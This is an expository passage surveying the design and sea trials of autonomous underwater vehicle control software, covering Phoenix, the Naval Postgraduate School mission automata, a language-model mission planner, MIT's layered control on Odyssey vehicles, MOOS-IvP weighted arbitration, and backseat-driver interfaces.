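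Several times a second, Phoenix's software updated a list of values covering position, speed, sensor readings and orders to the motors. In the laboratory, a simulator filled in the readings using mathematical models of the vehicle's motion and sonar instead of real sensors, and the rest of the program ran unchanged. This let several students at once test the actual control code without a vehicle. During the long repair, however, one version of the execution level developed around new hardware and another around the simulator, and in 1995 the team had to merge them one function at a time.

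The team used the simulator to develop software that recognized obstacles from sonar echoes and planned a route around them. They also tested a tool that let a user pick the phases of a mission from a menu and then generated the Prolog or C++ code. The tool cut the time needed to write a mission from hours to minutes and eliminated syntax errors. Generated missions ran first in the simulator and then in the test tank, the School's swimming pool and the harbor at Moss Landing, California.

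The tank measured 6 by 6 m, less than three vehicle lengths across. The team could check that Phoenix dived, turned and moved sideways on command, but the tank was too small to measure how fast it did so. The first real test of a long mission, a search for mines in shallow water, was in the harbor. Brutzman and colleagues report that "a seemingly endless series of minor hardware failures" stopped every attempt there. The team ran each component of the search separately but never the whole search.

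The Phoenix team concluded that the software's logic was correct. The harbor trials give that conclusion limited support, because much of a mission executive's work is deciding when one task is over and another should begin. Only the simulator and the simpler missions had tested those decisions at any length, and the team had not yet validated the simulator's models of motion and sonar against the real vehicle. The failures were in the hardware, so they are not evidence against the Rational Behavior Model. But an executive has to cope with such failures, and Phoenix usually responded to a system failure by aborting the mission.

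### Testing every path before launch

By this time the group was already moving away from using Prolog to reason. In Marco's mission, each phase could lead to only one next phase, and any problem ended the mission. The Phoenix chapter describes missions with separate exits for success and failure, so a search that found nothing could lead to the next search area. It also notes that the strict limits on the top level had made Prolog's full search engine unnecessary, leaving a finite state machine.

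The group had practical reasons to go further. Calling C functions from Prolog across two computers was cumbersome, and Phoenix's successor, Aries, used one computer and a simpler task sequencer. The group also came to see inference as a risk. When a program derives its next action from general rules, nobody can list in advance everything it might derive, and a contradiction between two rules may go unnoticed until the vehicle is at sea.

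Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, added a legal reason. If an armed or merely heavy vehicle does harm, a person has to answer for it, and they argued that a mission specialist could reasonably accept that responsibility after testing the orders exhaustively. Their standard example has five goals:

```
1 SEARCH AREA A        success -> 2          failure -> 3
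2 TAKE SAMPLE IN A     success -> 3          failure -> 5
3 SEARCH AREA B        success -> 4          failure -> 4
4 MEET SECOND VEHICLE  success -> 5          failure -> 5
5 RETURN TO BASE       success -> complete   failure -> abort
```

Brutzman and colleagues describe a mission execution automaton, in which the next goal depends only on the current goal and the reply, "success" or "failure". The automaton works the same way whether the reply comes from the vehicle, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, so an officer can rehearse the mission at a desk by playing the part of the vehicle.

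This mission has 18 possible sequences of replies, few enough to try in an afternoon. In one published rehearsal, the tester reported a successful search of area A, a failed sample and a safe return to base. The program announced that the mission had succeeded, although the vehicle had skipped area B and missed its rendezvous. The program followed its orders, and the commander may want this result, but it is odd that a failed sample cancels the rest of the work when a failed search does not. Most people would notice this more easily in a rehearsal than in the written orders.

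The method depends on missions being small and having no loops. A chain of 20 goals, each with two outcomes, has more than a million sequences of replies. Rehearsal also tests only the order of the goals. The tester types "success", but at sea the vehicle has to work out from noisy sensors whether a search has succeeded, and if it gets this wrong it will take the wrong branch of the mission, even if that branch was tested. Rehearsal also involves no clock, so it would not have exposed Marco's 60-second time limit.

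To cover some of this, the group ran the same mission in a simulator called AUV Workbench, which added time, distance and motion. The simulation used working tactical and execution software and a physical model of the vehicle.

The 2013 design also attached constraints to goals, such as staying out of a hazardous area. A vehicle trailing an enemy submarine toward a protected marine reserve would go home or refer the decision to a commander. At first, a violated constraint counted as an ordinary failure. Brutzman and colleagues suggested a separate third exit for violations, which the group had adopted by 2017. A search that found nothing could then lead to a different goal than one that strayed too close to a shipping lane. By then the group had also banned loops from the top level. Searching an unknown area cell by cell needs loops, so those searches stayed at the tactical level, where a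 timeout could end them.

### A language model as planner

In July 2025, Grimaldi, Cernicchiaro and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University, the University of Girona and the Open University of Cyprus took nearly the opposite approach. *Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions* used GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, for planning. Such a model generates text from patterns learned in training, and it can produce a fluent plan that the vehicle cannot carry out.

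The team tried to prevent this with two sources of reference data. A knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, recorded each vehicle's sensors, tools and possible actions. A taxonomy listed simple objects and what a vehicle may do with each. For example, a vehicle could only observe a cone, but it could also touch or manipulate a box. The software retrieved these facts and passed them to the model along with the battery level and the objects detected so far. The model then assessed whether the vehicle could perform the mission and produced a behavior tree for each task. During the mission, the model could replace the current tree with a more urgent one.

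All the tests took place in Stonefish, a simulator for marine robots. The team compared three versions of the system, with 20 missions for each:

| Information available to the model | Successful mission validation | Complete behavior trees |
|---|---|---|
| State of the vehicle and its surroundings | 21% | 15% |
| The same, plus the knowledge graph | 85% | 76% |
| The same, plus the knowledge graph and the taxonomy | 100% | 100% |

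Without either source, the model sometimes assigned retrieval jobs to vehicles with no manipulator arm and deep surveys to vehicles built for shallow water. The improvement is large, as one would expect when the model has a list of the vehicle's equipment.

The perfect score covers only validation, which meant judging correctly whether a vehicle could do a task, and completeness, which meant producing a valid tree for each task. It does not measure how well a vehicle carried out its plan. Twenty missions without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. The 21 percent score was presumably an average over something smaller than a mission, since no whole number of missions out of 20 gives that figure.

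Grimaldi and colleagues included no other planner in the comparison because, they wrote, no existing system was directly comparable. But a lookup table could also have been used to rule out sending a vehicle without an arm to pick something up. By 2017 the Postgraduate School group was using formal logic to reject missions that exceeded a vehicle's abilities. Comparing the planner with a checker of that kind would show how much the language model adds.

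The team also staged one longer scenario with two simulated vehicles. They deliberately gave the first, Alpha, a low battery and a faulty object detector. Alpha surveyed the seabed and misidentified an object, so a human operator sent out the second vehicle, Beta. Alpha passed its data to Beta by light signals, and Beta circled the object and corrected the error. This shows that the parts can work together on a problem chosen in advance.

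Tests in real water were left for later, and communication would be one of the first obstacles. The planner used GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's online service and refreshed its data every second. A submerged vehicle with an acoustic link like the Brigham Young fleet's could not do that, so it would need a model small enough to carry on board or would have to plan at a docking station. GPT-3.5-turbo was also already old in 2025, so its 21 percent is a poor guide to what a current model could do without the reference data.

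Testing would remain difficult even with better models. An officer can rehearse all 18 sequences in the Postgraduate School's example because they exist before launch, but not a behavior tree that the model will produce halfway through the mission. Grimaldi and colleagues warn that earlier methods for growing behavior trees during a mission made it harder for users to predict what the vehicle would do, and the same objection applies to their own system.

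### Currents, dropouts and slow failures

Marco's mission controlled depth and heading but not horizontal position. In the still water of the tank this hardly mattered. In a current of 0.2 m/s, Phoenix would have drifted 12 m, twice the width of the tank, during the 60-second sonar sweep, which would have blurred its sonar picture. The log would still have recorded a completed mission, because the depth and heading would have been correct.

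Phoenix's command language had an instruction for setting a current in the simulator. The person running a simulation knows the current exactly, but a vehicle at sea has to estimate it. Phoenix's navigation software attributed unexplained drift to the current, so its estimate also included the effects of errors in speed and heading and could change whenever the vehicle turned. Phoenix could hover precisely only while that estimate was good.

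Sonar is harder to simulate. The Phoenix simulator traced straight lines from the vehicle to the nearest object, which the team considered adequate at ranges up to about 30 m. Over longer distances, differences in temperature and salinity bend the sound, and echoes may arrive by several routes or drop out. Even at short range, real sonar data arrived after unpredictable delays. Marco had to handle the data in a separate program so that the thruster controls would not stall while waiting for an echo.

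Phoenix's software also ignored any position measurement that disagreed sharply with its prediction, but if the disagreement lasted more than 15 seconds, the vehicle surfaced for a GPS fix. A simulator can confirm that this rule works as written, but not that 15 seconds is the right limit, because that depends on how long real dropouts last.

The tests were least informative about faults that develop slowly. Phoenix's batteries lasted 90 to 120 minutes, so no single run could reveal a problem that takes days to appear. The team filled the hull with air at slightly above atmospheric pressure so that a small leak would produce a visible trail of bubbles, but this warning relied on people watching the tank and would be useless under ice. The simulated ocean had no equivalent of the flood or the hydrogen explosion, which delayed the project far more than any error in the mission logic.

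Time limits catch some gradual faults. A weakening thruster would make each dive slower until one exceeded its 60-second limit and the vehicle tried to surface. But the limit has to be long enough for a healthy vehicle in poor conditions, such as with a cold battery or slightly wrong ballast, and a few dives in a tank are not enough to determine how long that is.

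## Sea trials of layered behaviors

While the Naval Postgraduate School was writing mission rules in Prolog, a laboratory at MIT was trying to run a vehicle without a planner. MIT Sea Grant, the university's marine research program, founded its AUV Laboratory in 1989 with the challenge of building a vehicle that cost less than $100,000, could dive to 6,000 m and was light enough for two people to lift, as MIT Sea Grant's *Focus* recalled in 2007. A small, cheap vehicle could carry only a modest computer. Layered control suited it because simple behaviors need little processing and no map of the world. Over the next decade the laboratory used layered control in rivers, the Arctic and the deep Pacific, which gave it far more time at sea than MAUV or Phoenix had.

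### From an office robot to Sea Squirt

The idea of layered behaviors came from work on land robots. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) describes a control system built in layers, each of which gave the robot a further level of competence. The layers consisted of simple modules that ran without a common clock and exchanged short messages. Once a layer worked, an engineer could add another on top, which could take over a lower layer's role by suppressing its output. Brooks called this subsumption. He intended the system for a robot that would wander around the laboratory's offices and map them, but the 1985 paper demonstrated it on a simulated robot.

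Kim (1997), in *Remote Monitoring and Control of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, illustrates the appeal of layered control with a robot following a zigzag wall. A planning robot would map the wall, predict where it continued, drive there and start again, and a faulty sensor could spoil the map. A layered robot could do the job with three behaviors. One keeps it a minimum distance from any wall. Another, with lower priority, keeps the wall to one side as the robot moves forward. The third checks whether the robot is circling endlessly and, if so, sends it straight ahead in a random direction for a while. Together they make the robot follow the wall, but an operator can't tell from any one of them exactly how it will do so.

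The laboratory first tried this under water on Sea Squirt, a 27 kg test vehicle with three thrusters that could dive to about 60 m and run for about two hours. Its initial mission was to reach a fixed target while avoiding obstacles. In 1990 James Bellingham, the physicist who ran the laboratory, and three colleagues published *Keeping Layered Control Simple*. Brooks's modules resolved conflicts by inhibiting or suppressing one another. Ridao and colleagues credit Bellingham's group with adding masking, which presumably let one behavior rule out part of another's command without replacing it.

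The group also learned to limit how many behaviors ran at once. Bellingham, Bales and colleagues, in *Demonstration of a High-Performance, Low-Cost Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, warned in 1993 that the complexity of layered control rises rapidly with the number of active behaviors. A simple count of the pairs that could conflict shows why. For *n* behaviors:

> pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Twelve behaviors make 66 pairs, and the author of a mission has to think about every pair that might issue conflicting commands.

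Their remedy was state-configured layered control. The operator builds a mission from blocks such as "survey an area" or "home on an acoustic source". Each block activates only the behaviors it needs, and transition rules determine when the vehicle moves to another block. A small mission might look like this:

```
STATE    ACTIVE BEHAVIORS, highest priority first    LEAVE WHEN
TRANSIT  depth envelope, waypoint                    at survey area  -> SURVEY
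SURVEY   obstacle, depth envelope, survey lines      last line done  -> HOME
HOME     obstacle, depth envelope, acoustic homing   at recovery net -> end
```

Dividing 12 behaviors equally among four states leaves 12 pairs of behaviors to check instead of 66, and an operator can read the order of the states before launch. But a behavior protects the vehicle only in the states that include it. This mission's TRANSIT state omits the obstacle behavior, so the vehicle will not steer around obstacles on its way to the survey area.

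### One control cycle

Odyssey II, a later MIT vehicle, ran its control software five times a second. In each cycle the computer read the sensors, worked out the vehicle's position, ran the active behaviors, set the fins and propeller, and logged the data. In the simple arbitration scheme Kim describes, the lowest-priority behavior produced a command and passed it to the behavior ranked above it, which could change the command before passing it on.

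Suppose a vehicle is heading due east at a depth of 39 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s. Its waypoint lies due east at a depth of 60 m. The operator has set a depth envelope of 5 to 40 m, and the sonar has just detected something 30 m ahead, slightly to the right. The command changes as it moves up through the priorities:

| Behavior, lowest priority first | Heading | Depth | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint requests | 090° | 60 m | 1.5 m/s |
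| Depth envelope changes | no change | 40 m | no change |
| Obstacle changes | 050° | no change | 1.0 m/s |
| Final command | 050° | 40 m | 1.0 m/s |

The vehicle turns left, slows down and levels off at 40 m. A fifth of a second later it has moved about 30 cm, and the computer repeats the calculation from scratch. When the object is safely behind the vehicle, the obstacle behavior stops changing the heading. The waypoint behavior has been recomputing the bearing all along, so it can steer the vehicle back toward its target without a prewritten plan for the detour.

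In *Applying AUV Lessons and Technologies to Autonomous Surface Craft Development*, Manley, Curran and colleagues use the same conflict between a deep waypoint and a depth envelope to explain why the envelope needs the higher priority. The safety limit therefore overrides the mission, whereas Brooks let a more ambitious layer override a simpler one.

Priority determines which command the vehicle follows, but the behaviors' requirements still conflict. The vehicle in the example will arrive 20 m above its waypoint and stay at that depth. If the waypoint behavior counts an arrival only within 5 m of the requested depth, the vehicle will keep trying to reach it until the attempt times out.

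The ranking can also be wrong for a particular situation. If the obstacle behavior requested a depth of 3 m to climb over the object, the vehicle would leave its envelope and might meet a boat. If the ranking were reversed, the vehicle would stay at 5 m and might hit the object. Strict priority discards the losing request. IvP, a later method, instead lets behaviors score many possible commands and looks for a compromise.

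A sample Odyssey II mission file in Kim's thesis shows how operators used priorities in practice. Simplified, it contains three behaviors:

```
mission_timer        1   end the mission after 900 s
set_rudder           2   rudder 20 degrees, depth 2 m, 0.6 m/s, for 900 s
survey_dead_reckon   3   four survey cycles, depth 2 m, 1.05 m/s
```

The vehicle surveys first, then circles until the timer ends the mission. The file sets this order only through priority numbers. A higher number apparently means a higher priority, so the survey's commands replace the circling commands until the survey is over. Someone who assumed that lower numbers took priority could launch a vehicle that circled for 15 minutes and surveyed nothing.

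Kim also describes a level above the behaviors, which the laboratory had not finished by 1997. Through it, an operator would have asked for data from a certain place at a certain resolution, and the software would have chosen suitable behaviors. Without that level, a person chose the behaviors and their priorities before launch, and the list stayed fixed during a fully autonomous mission.

### Odyssey at sea

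The first Odyssey was 2.2 m long. Its hardware cost about $50,000, excluding sensors and sophisticated navigation, so it met the price target comfortably. At 195 kg it was well beyond what two people could lift, though Odyssey II came down to about 120 kg. The main early trials were these:

| Date | Place | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 1992 | Boston area | 24 days of operations by the 1993 report, including a depth map of Nahant Bay | Bellingham and colleagues |
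| December 1992 to January 1993 | Bellingshausen Sea, Antarctica | Launch and recovery worked; rough seas ended the tests early | Bellingham and colleagues |
| Same cruise | Palmer Station, Antarctica | About 15 bottom-following runs, with minor collisions | Bellingham and colleagues |
| Same cruise | Drake Passage | Three missions, to 30 m at most; the vehicle was hard to find afterward | Bellingham and colleagues |
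| Spring 1994 | Beaufort Sea, Arctic | Out-and-back missions under ice, homing into a net; the floe began to break up after nine days | MIT Sea Grant |
| 1994 and 1995 | Juan de Fuca Ridge, Pacific | Untethered dives as deep as 1,400 m | MIT Sea Grant |
| June 1996 | Haro Strait, off Vancouver Island | Two vehicles made 67 dives in 21 days without a failure of the basic vehicle | MIT Sea Grant |

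The runs at Palmer Station tested the behaviors most directly. The vehicle dived to a preset limit, typically 20 m, and headed for the shore. Once the water was shallow enough, it followed the bottom at a height of 2 m. When the water was too shallow to continue, it shut off its thruster and ended the mission. The seabed rose steeply there, and on several runs the vehicle coasted into the rocks after the thruster stopped. At Odyssey's cruising speed of 5 km/h, it would cover 2 m in about 1.4 seconds.

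Bellingham and colleagues concluded that a vehicle working close to rough ground needs a forward-looking sonar. The rule for ending the mission was also partly at fault. It stopped the propeller just when the vehicle most needed to turn away, and fins steer poorly as a vehicle slows. The bottom-following behavior may have worked perfectly until then.

In the Drake Passage, the difficulties came after the missions, when the team struggled to locate the vehicle on the surface with the tracking system. The ship could barely detect the vehicle's radio beacon at 500 m, and its white hull was almost invisible among the waves, so the team made a bright yellow one. Years later, an Odyssey II disappeared on Lake Michigan. Hours afterward, somebody radioed to ask whether anyone was missing a yellow dolphin. An engineer had already given the vehicle up for lost.

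The best numbers come from Haro Strait, where 67 dives produced "no failures of the base vehicles." If the dives were similar and independent, that record is compatible at 95 percent confidence with a failure rate of up to 4.4 percent per dive. This was impressive for a research vehicle in 1996, and the team lost only one day to weather. The record covers only failures of the base vehicles, so some dives may still have strayed from their intended paths or returned no useful data. No one ran a scripted or planning executive on the same dives, so it is also unclear how much of the reliability came from layered control.

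The laboratory backed up the first Odyssey's behaviors with a separate watchdog board that controlled power to the thruster, fins and drop weight. If the main computer stopped contacting the board at regular intervals, the board dropped the weight and cut the power, so the vehicle would surface if its program froze. The board did the same when the maximum mission time ran out, unless an operator had connected a cable and entered an "ok". This protection would have worked equally well with a planner or a script.

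### A wreck on a steep slope

On a later expedition, surveying conflicted with avoiding the bottom, and no order of priorities could settle the conflict. In June 2001 the laboratory took Xanthos, an upgraded Odyssey, to the Greek island of Nisiros to film a shipwreck on the steep underwater slope of a volcano. Manley and colleagues first tried ordinary survey patterns, but the vehicle aborted its dives to avoid the bottom. When they relaxed the safety settings, it got stuck on ridges.

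Following the waypoints would have taken the vehicle closer to the slope than the safety limits allowed. Priority could determine only which of the two requirements the vehicle would violate, so the team changed the mission. They sent Xanthos straight down to the suspected wreck and quickly back up to a safe depth, a maneuver they called a "dive bomb". It confirmed the wreck's location but did not produce the extensive video survey they had wanted.

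A planner would not necessarily have done better, because finding the same maneuver would have required a good map of the slope and a model of how closely the vehicle could follow it. The people on the ship apparently worked out the maneuver by watching the earlier dives fail.

### Steering by radio

In October and November 1995, Kim and colleagues tested whether an operator could change an Odyssey II mission while it was running. The vehicle ran about 2 m below the surface of the Charles River, towing a boogie board carrying a radio modem. The team used radio in place of the acoustic link the laboratory planned to use later. On November 7, they steered the vehicle in a rough rectangle by sending it new headings.

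Two weeks later the vehicle nearly collided with a crew boat. The operators thought the boat would pass between them and the vehicle, so they ordered the vehicle to head away. They soon realized this had sent it into the boat's path and ordered it back, but the radio link dropped out. The vehicle kept going and crossed well ahead of the boat. Then the modem delivered the delayed order, and the vehicle turned around. The team went out in a boat and grabbed the float by hand.

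The software had carried out every command it received, but a heading command had no time limit, so one that was sensible for a few seconds remained in force after the operators lost contact. Kim concluded that operators should treat any command as possibly the last one the vehicle will receive. That same day, the team added a rule that made the vehicle circle after 60 seconds without a new command.

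The new rule limited the harm from an outdated command, but at 1.35 m/s, the speed Kim assumed for dead reckoning, the vehicle would still travel about 80 m before it began to circle. It could not avoid a boat while circling. Circling was a useful default for a quiet stretch of river, and Kim suggested that a vehicle with a reliable position estimate could also avoid crossing a preset boundary.

With the circling rule in place, an operator steered the vehicle over the internet from the laboratory, several blocks away, while a colleague on the dock watched and sent the abort commands. In April 1996 the team steered the vehicle through most of the letters "MIT" in Buzzards Bay, until an operator error and an approaching storm ended the run. These trials showed that layered software could accept new tasks during a mission. The team didn't test it over an acoustic link, where messages are slower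 and dropouts can last much longer.

### From layers to sequences

Bellingham carried the approach to two other organizations. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Bellingham, 2014), he co-founded Bluefin Robotics in 1997 and became director of engineering at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI), in California, in 1999. It lists 20 field operations with AUVs between December 1992 and September 2000. Engineers from MIT, MBARI and Bluefin then rewrote the Odyssey software from scratch in C++ for the Atlantic Layer Tracking Experiment, an Arctic Ocean project, and based the new control scheme on Odyssey II's. Because many of the same people were involved, the spread of layered control from MIT to MBARI is weaker evidence than two independent choices would have been.

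The rewritten parts did move easily between vehicles. Odyssey IIc steered with a rudder and elevators, and Odyssey III with a swiveling propeller, but Manley and colleagues needed only different drivers, the small programs that operate particular hardware. They also put the software on AutoCat, a surface craft with two electric trolling motors, by setting the depth to zero. AutoCat had completed only simple checks in the Charles River by then, but the layered control code needed no changes.

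Bluefin later described its own controller as layered too, but the layers in *Huxley* separate the major control functions and are closer to the levels of a hierarchy than to Brooks's competing behaviors. A vehicle whose controller is called layered therefore may not use subsumption.

By 2008 MBARI's engineers were describing the controllers then in use on AUVs as a variant of subsumption. The behaviors included getting a GPS fix, descending to a set depth, driving to a waypoint and staying within a depth envelope. Before launch, an operator set each behavior's start and end times, maximum duration and any other settings. The engineers observed that missions in practice were mostly behaviors run one after another, which they considered equivalent to a fixed plan with slightly flexible timing.

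They also complained that the architecture did nothing to manage interactions between behaviors, which left that work to the people who wrote the behaviors and missions. These engineers were arguing for T-REX, an onboard planner, and had reason to stress the old system's limits. But they knew how people at their own institute wrote missions, and the Odyssey II file from a decade earlier supports their criticism. It used priorities to run a survey and then a circle, which a script could have expressed in two lines.

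MBARI next kept the behaviors and improved the script for Tethys, a new long-range AUV. *Scripting language for state configured layered control of the Tethys long range* (Godin, Bellingham and colleagues, 2010) introduced Tethys script, a mission language that uses XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with a tag. Mission planners do not have to be programmers. More experienced users can write new behaviors in the same language, and their mistakes cannot crash the vehicle's operating system.

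Because its missions were long, Tethys also had to save power, so the script had to be simple to execute. Godin and colleagues expected this simplicity to reduce failures as well. They also expected the vehicle to change unpredictably during a long mission, so the design let users write missions without an accurate model of the vehicle, whereas a symbolic planner needs a model of what each action will do.

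The original appeal of Brooks's subsumption was that complex behavior could arise from simple modules without anyone writing it out. Tethys script still carried the name of state-configured layered control, but Godin and colleagues wanted users to have "a high degree of certainty" at launch that the vehicle would do what they intended. Operators' need for predictability took priority, and behavior-based control remained mainly as a library of components for scripts to use.

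One part of the theory of layered control survived in the library. A depth envelope runs alongside a survey and corrects the vehicle's depth while the survey continues. A scripted mission that checks its limits only between steps would detect a depth error late, and one that treats every violation as a fault would end over a small error. Layered control handles such corrections well when there are only a few behaviors to rank, and the drift toward sequences kept that number small.

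## Sea trials of weighted arbitration and the backseat driver

While MBARI was moving from layered control toward scripts, another group at MIT worked with the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, on a system called MOOS-IvP. It kept several behaviors running at once but changed how conflicts between them were resolved. Each behavior scores every command the vehicle could follow, and the software picks the command with the best weighted total. The group usually ran MOOS-IvP on a separate computer that sent its decisions to the manufacturer's controller, an arrangement called the backseat driver.

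Weighted arbitration and the backseat driver do not depend on each other, since the backseat computer could run a planner or a script instead. They spread together partly because the US Office of Naval Research funded the software and many of the trials.

### Scoring every command

MOOS, the Mission Oriented Operating Suite, passes messages between programs through a central database. The mission executive is one of those programs, the IvP Helm, where IvP stands for interval programming. One to four times a second, the helm collects a function from each active behavior. Benjamin and colleagues give this rule for combining them:

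> chosen command = the *x* that maximizes Σ *wᵢfᵢ*(*x*)

Here *x* is a combination of heading, speed and depth, *fᵢ*(*x*) is the score behavior *i* gives it, and *wᵢ* is that behavior's weight.

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a waypoint due east, and another craft is crossing its path. Speed and depth are fixed, the waypoint behavior has a weight of 1, and four headings are possible:

| Heading | Waypoint score | Avoidance score | Total if avoidance has weight 1 | Total if avoidance has weight 2 |
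|---|---|---|---|---|
| 090° | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 070° | 85 | 75 | **160** | 235 |
| 050° | 55 | 95 | 150 | **245** |
| 030° | 20 | 100 | 120 | 220 |

With equal weights the vehicle steers 070°, a heading that neither behavior scores highest. Under fixed priority, the avoidance behavior alone would set the heading and turn the vehicle 60 degrees to 030°, although a 40-degree turn to 050° is nearly as safe. If the avoidance weight doubles, the best heading becomes 050°. The real collision-avoidance behavior raises its weight steadily from zero, when the other craft is far off, to a maximum as the range closes.

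The collision behavior scores each possible heading and speed by calculating how close the two craft would come, assuming the other craft holds its course. The mission's author sets one distance within which a pass scores as badly as a collision and another beyond which all passes score equally well.

Voting is closely related to this method. Each behavior votes for or against candidate actions, and an arbiter picks the action with the most support. Ridao and colleagues describe a voting scheme called the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation on Oberon, a submersible at the University of Sydney, but give no trial results for it.

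According to Benjamin and colleagues, the earlier voting method decided each variable separately, whereas the IvP Helm scores heading and speed together. This can matter in a near miss, where a vehicle might avoid a ship either by holding its course and slowing down or by turning and keeping its speed. Separate votes could result in the vehicle holding its course and keeping its speed, the one combination that leads to a collision.

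Scoring combinations takes more computing. Benjamin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of two variables with 251,001 possible points. Their software approximates the function with flat or sloping pieces, using 7,056 equal pieces in one version and 225 in another that puts small pieces only where the function bends sharply. The solver then looks for the best overlap between pieces from different behaviors, and discards any group of overlaps that cannot beat the best total found so far. Starting from the previous command roughly doubles its speed. The solver always finds the highest total for the approximated functions, but whether the resulting command is sensible depends on the weights.

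The weights are the main difficulty. In the example, a waypoint weight of 6 against an avoidance weight of 1 would give 090° a total of 600 and 070° a total of 585, so the vehicle would hold 090°, which the avoidance behavior scores at zero. Badly chosen weights can always make a weighted sum trade safety for progress, which a fixed priority for safety would prevent. Benjamin and colleagues advise checking the weights in simulation. They also kept some limits out of the sum. One behavior watches the boundary of the operating area, the maximum depth and the total mission time. It does not score commands, but orders the vehicle to stop when it crosses a limit, and most AUVs then float to the surface.

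Schneider and Schmidt (2010), in *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks*, recorded a compromise of this kind at sea. In January 2008, off La Spezia in Italy, two robotic kayaks followed an AUV to relay its acoustic messages to a ship. Their assigned positions were 100 m behind the AUV, one on each side of its wake. Both kayaks traveled to the left of these positions because a heavily weighted collision-avoidance behavior was also steering them away from the ship. They kept relaying messages, though from slightly worse positions. Under strict priority, they might have stopped following the AUV until they were clear of the ship.

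### Who controls the vehicle

In earlier experiments, MIT ran every vehicle with its own software. That became impractical when the laboratory joined PLUSNet, a Navy-funded project to watch coastal waters with a network of AUVs and gliders from several makers. *GOATS 2005*, a September 2006 progress report by Schmidt, Leonard and Battle, explains that the makers' proprietary control software was robust and worth keeping. It handled depth control, steering and emergencies, all of which depend on the particular hull. MIT's software would decide only where the vehicle should go.

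The Bluefin vehicles took orders in only one type of message, which contained a heading, a depth and a speed. If the sender left one of these blank, the vehicle kept to the previous value. If no message arrived for a set period, the controller aborted the mission and brought the vehicle to the surface, using emergency measures if necessary.

Bluefin's controller treats these messages as requests. *Huxley* explains that a customer's computer can read data directly from the sensors but cannot send anything directly to the motors, fins or sensor drivers. Its requests go to the executive layer, which also runs the mission plan and monitors the vehicle's health. This layer can refuse requests, such as one to drive into the seabed. The computer can also request to stop the mission, insert a new task or make a short detour to look at something. The interface is an optional component, so Bluefin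 can ship the same core software to customers who want only a fixed survey.

The most detailed account of a backseat interface concerns the Iver2, a small AUV made by Ocean Server Technology of Massachusetts. Eickstedt and Sideleau, in *The Backseat Control Architecture for Autonomous Robotic Vehicles*, described the three that the Naval Undersea Warfare Center was operating in 2009. Each was about 1.65 m long, weighed about 23 kg and could run for 4 to 12 hours. MOOS-IvP ran on a second computer and usually sent one message a second over a serial cable. The message had five fields:

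```
heading    depth    maximum pitch angle    speed    timeout
```

The timeout guards against outdated orders like the one that sent an Odyssey II toward a boat in 1995. Every order on the Iver2 expires, and the maker's controller then takes over and runs a mission the operator loaded before launch, such as going to a safe place and parking there.

The vehicle can travel some distance after the helm program crashes. The interface program keeps sending commands until its own timeout expires, and the manufacturer's controller then follows the last command until the timeout in that message runs out. If both timeouts were 10 seconds, an Iver2 at its top speed of 4 knots would cover about 40 m after the crash. Shorter timeouts reduce that distance but make it more likely that a brief delay will end a mission unnecessarily. The helm repeats even unchanged orders in every cycle, because the controller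 might otherwise treat the helm as stopped.

The maker's controller also has safety rules that the back seat cannot override. An operator can set limits on depth, height above the bottom, mission time and dive angle. Other rules trigger when the vehicle leaks, makes no forward progress, fails to descend during a dive, or fails to rise while surfacing. The rule for dives would rescue the vehicle that got stuck in DIVE in the earlier state-machine example. When a rule triggers, the controller ignores the back seat and follows a prepared route along the surface to a recovery point.

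One exception to the separation is a message type that lets the back seat set the fins and propeller directly, for vehicles so heavily modified that the maker's settings no longer suit them. Eickstedt and Sideleau concede that this arguably contradicts the purpose of the design.

### STARFISH and its pool of drivers

The National University of Singapore uses the term "backseat driver" differently, to separate the programs that propose where to go from those that take the vehicle there. The university built both the STARFISH vehicles and their control software, so there is no division between a customer's program and a manufacturer's.

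STARFISH's software, like Phoenix's, is modeled on a submarine's crew. In *Design and Development of Command and Control System for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Tan, Chitre and colleagues describe an early version in which a program called the Captain supervised the mission using if-then rules. Another program, the Safety Officer, checked the equipment for faults. If it detected a critical one, such as a leak, it could cut the power and drop ballast without involving the Captain. This last-resort response was outside the mission logic, much as the watchdog board was on the first Odyssey.

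As the missions grew more varied, one program in the supervisory level accumulated too many jobs and became unreliable and hard to maintain. Tan and Chitre, in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Command and Control System for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, therefore divided the work among a pool of backseat drivers, each able to plan one kind of task. A mission leg now begins like this:

1. The Captain announces the type of leg, such as a survey, along with its position and limits.
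2. Every backseat driver that can handle that type replies within a set time.
3. If several reply, the Captain chooses one from a fixed table of priorities. If none replies, it aborts the mission.
4. The chosen driver supplies points to visit, and other programs turn these into a path and then into steering commands.

The driver can replace its points during the leg, and another driver with a higher priority can interrupt it. Tan and Chitre chose this method over user-defined objective functions. The Captain chooses a single driver for each leg, so there are no scores to balance and an operator can see which program is in charge. But the vehicle cannot steer a compromise heading, as the kayaks did. If it needs to survey an area while staying within acoustic range of another vehicle, one driver has to do both.

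### The trials

The main trials covered a wide range of vehicles and tasks:

| Date | Place and vehicles | Orders | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Monterey Bay, California; MIT and Bluefin AUVs | Circle in a hexagon, then move 500 m west on an acoustic command | Completed with smooth turns | Schmidt and colleagues |
| July to August 2008 | Pianosa, Italy; five or six undersea vehicles, plus surface craft | Follow another AUV; avoid a buoy and another AUV | Worked, but mishaps led to changes in the software | Benjamin and colleagues |
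| August 2008 | Pianosa; Iver2 | Find the layer where temperature changes fastest and stay near it | Sampled the full depth, then concentrated on about 10 m | Eickstedt and Sideleau |
| March to April 2009 | Panama City, Florida; two Bluefin-21s | Circle a target together at a fixed angle | Completed; acoustic links in the area failed for tens of minutes at a time | Benjamin and colleagues; Schneider and Schmidt |
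| By 2009 | Charles River, Boston; Iver2 | Trace a hexagon 1 m down, then return and park | Completed, but the hexagon was distorted | Eickstedt and Sideleau |
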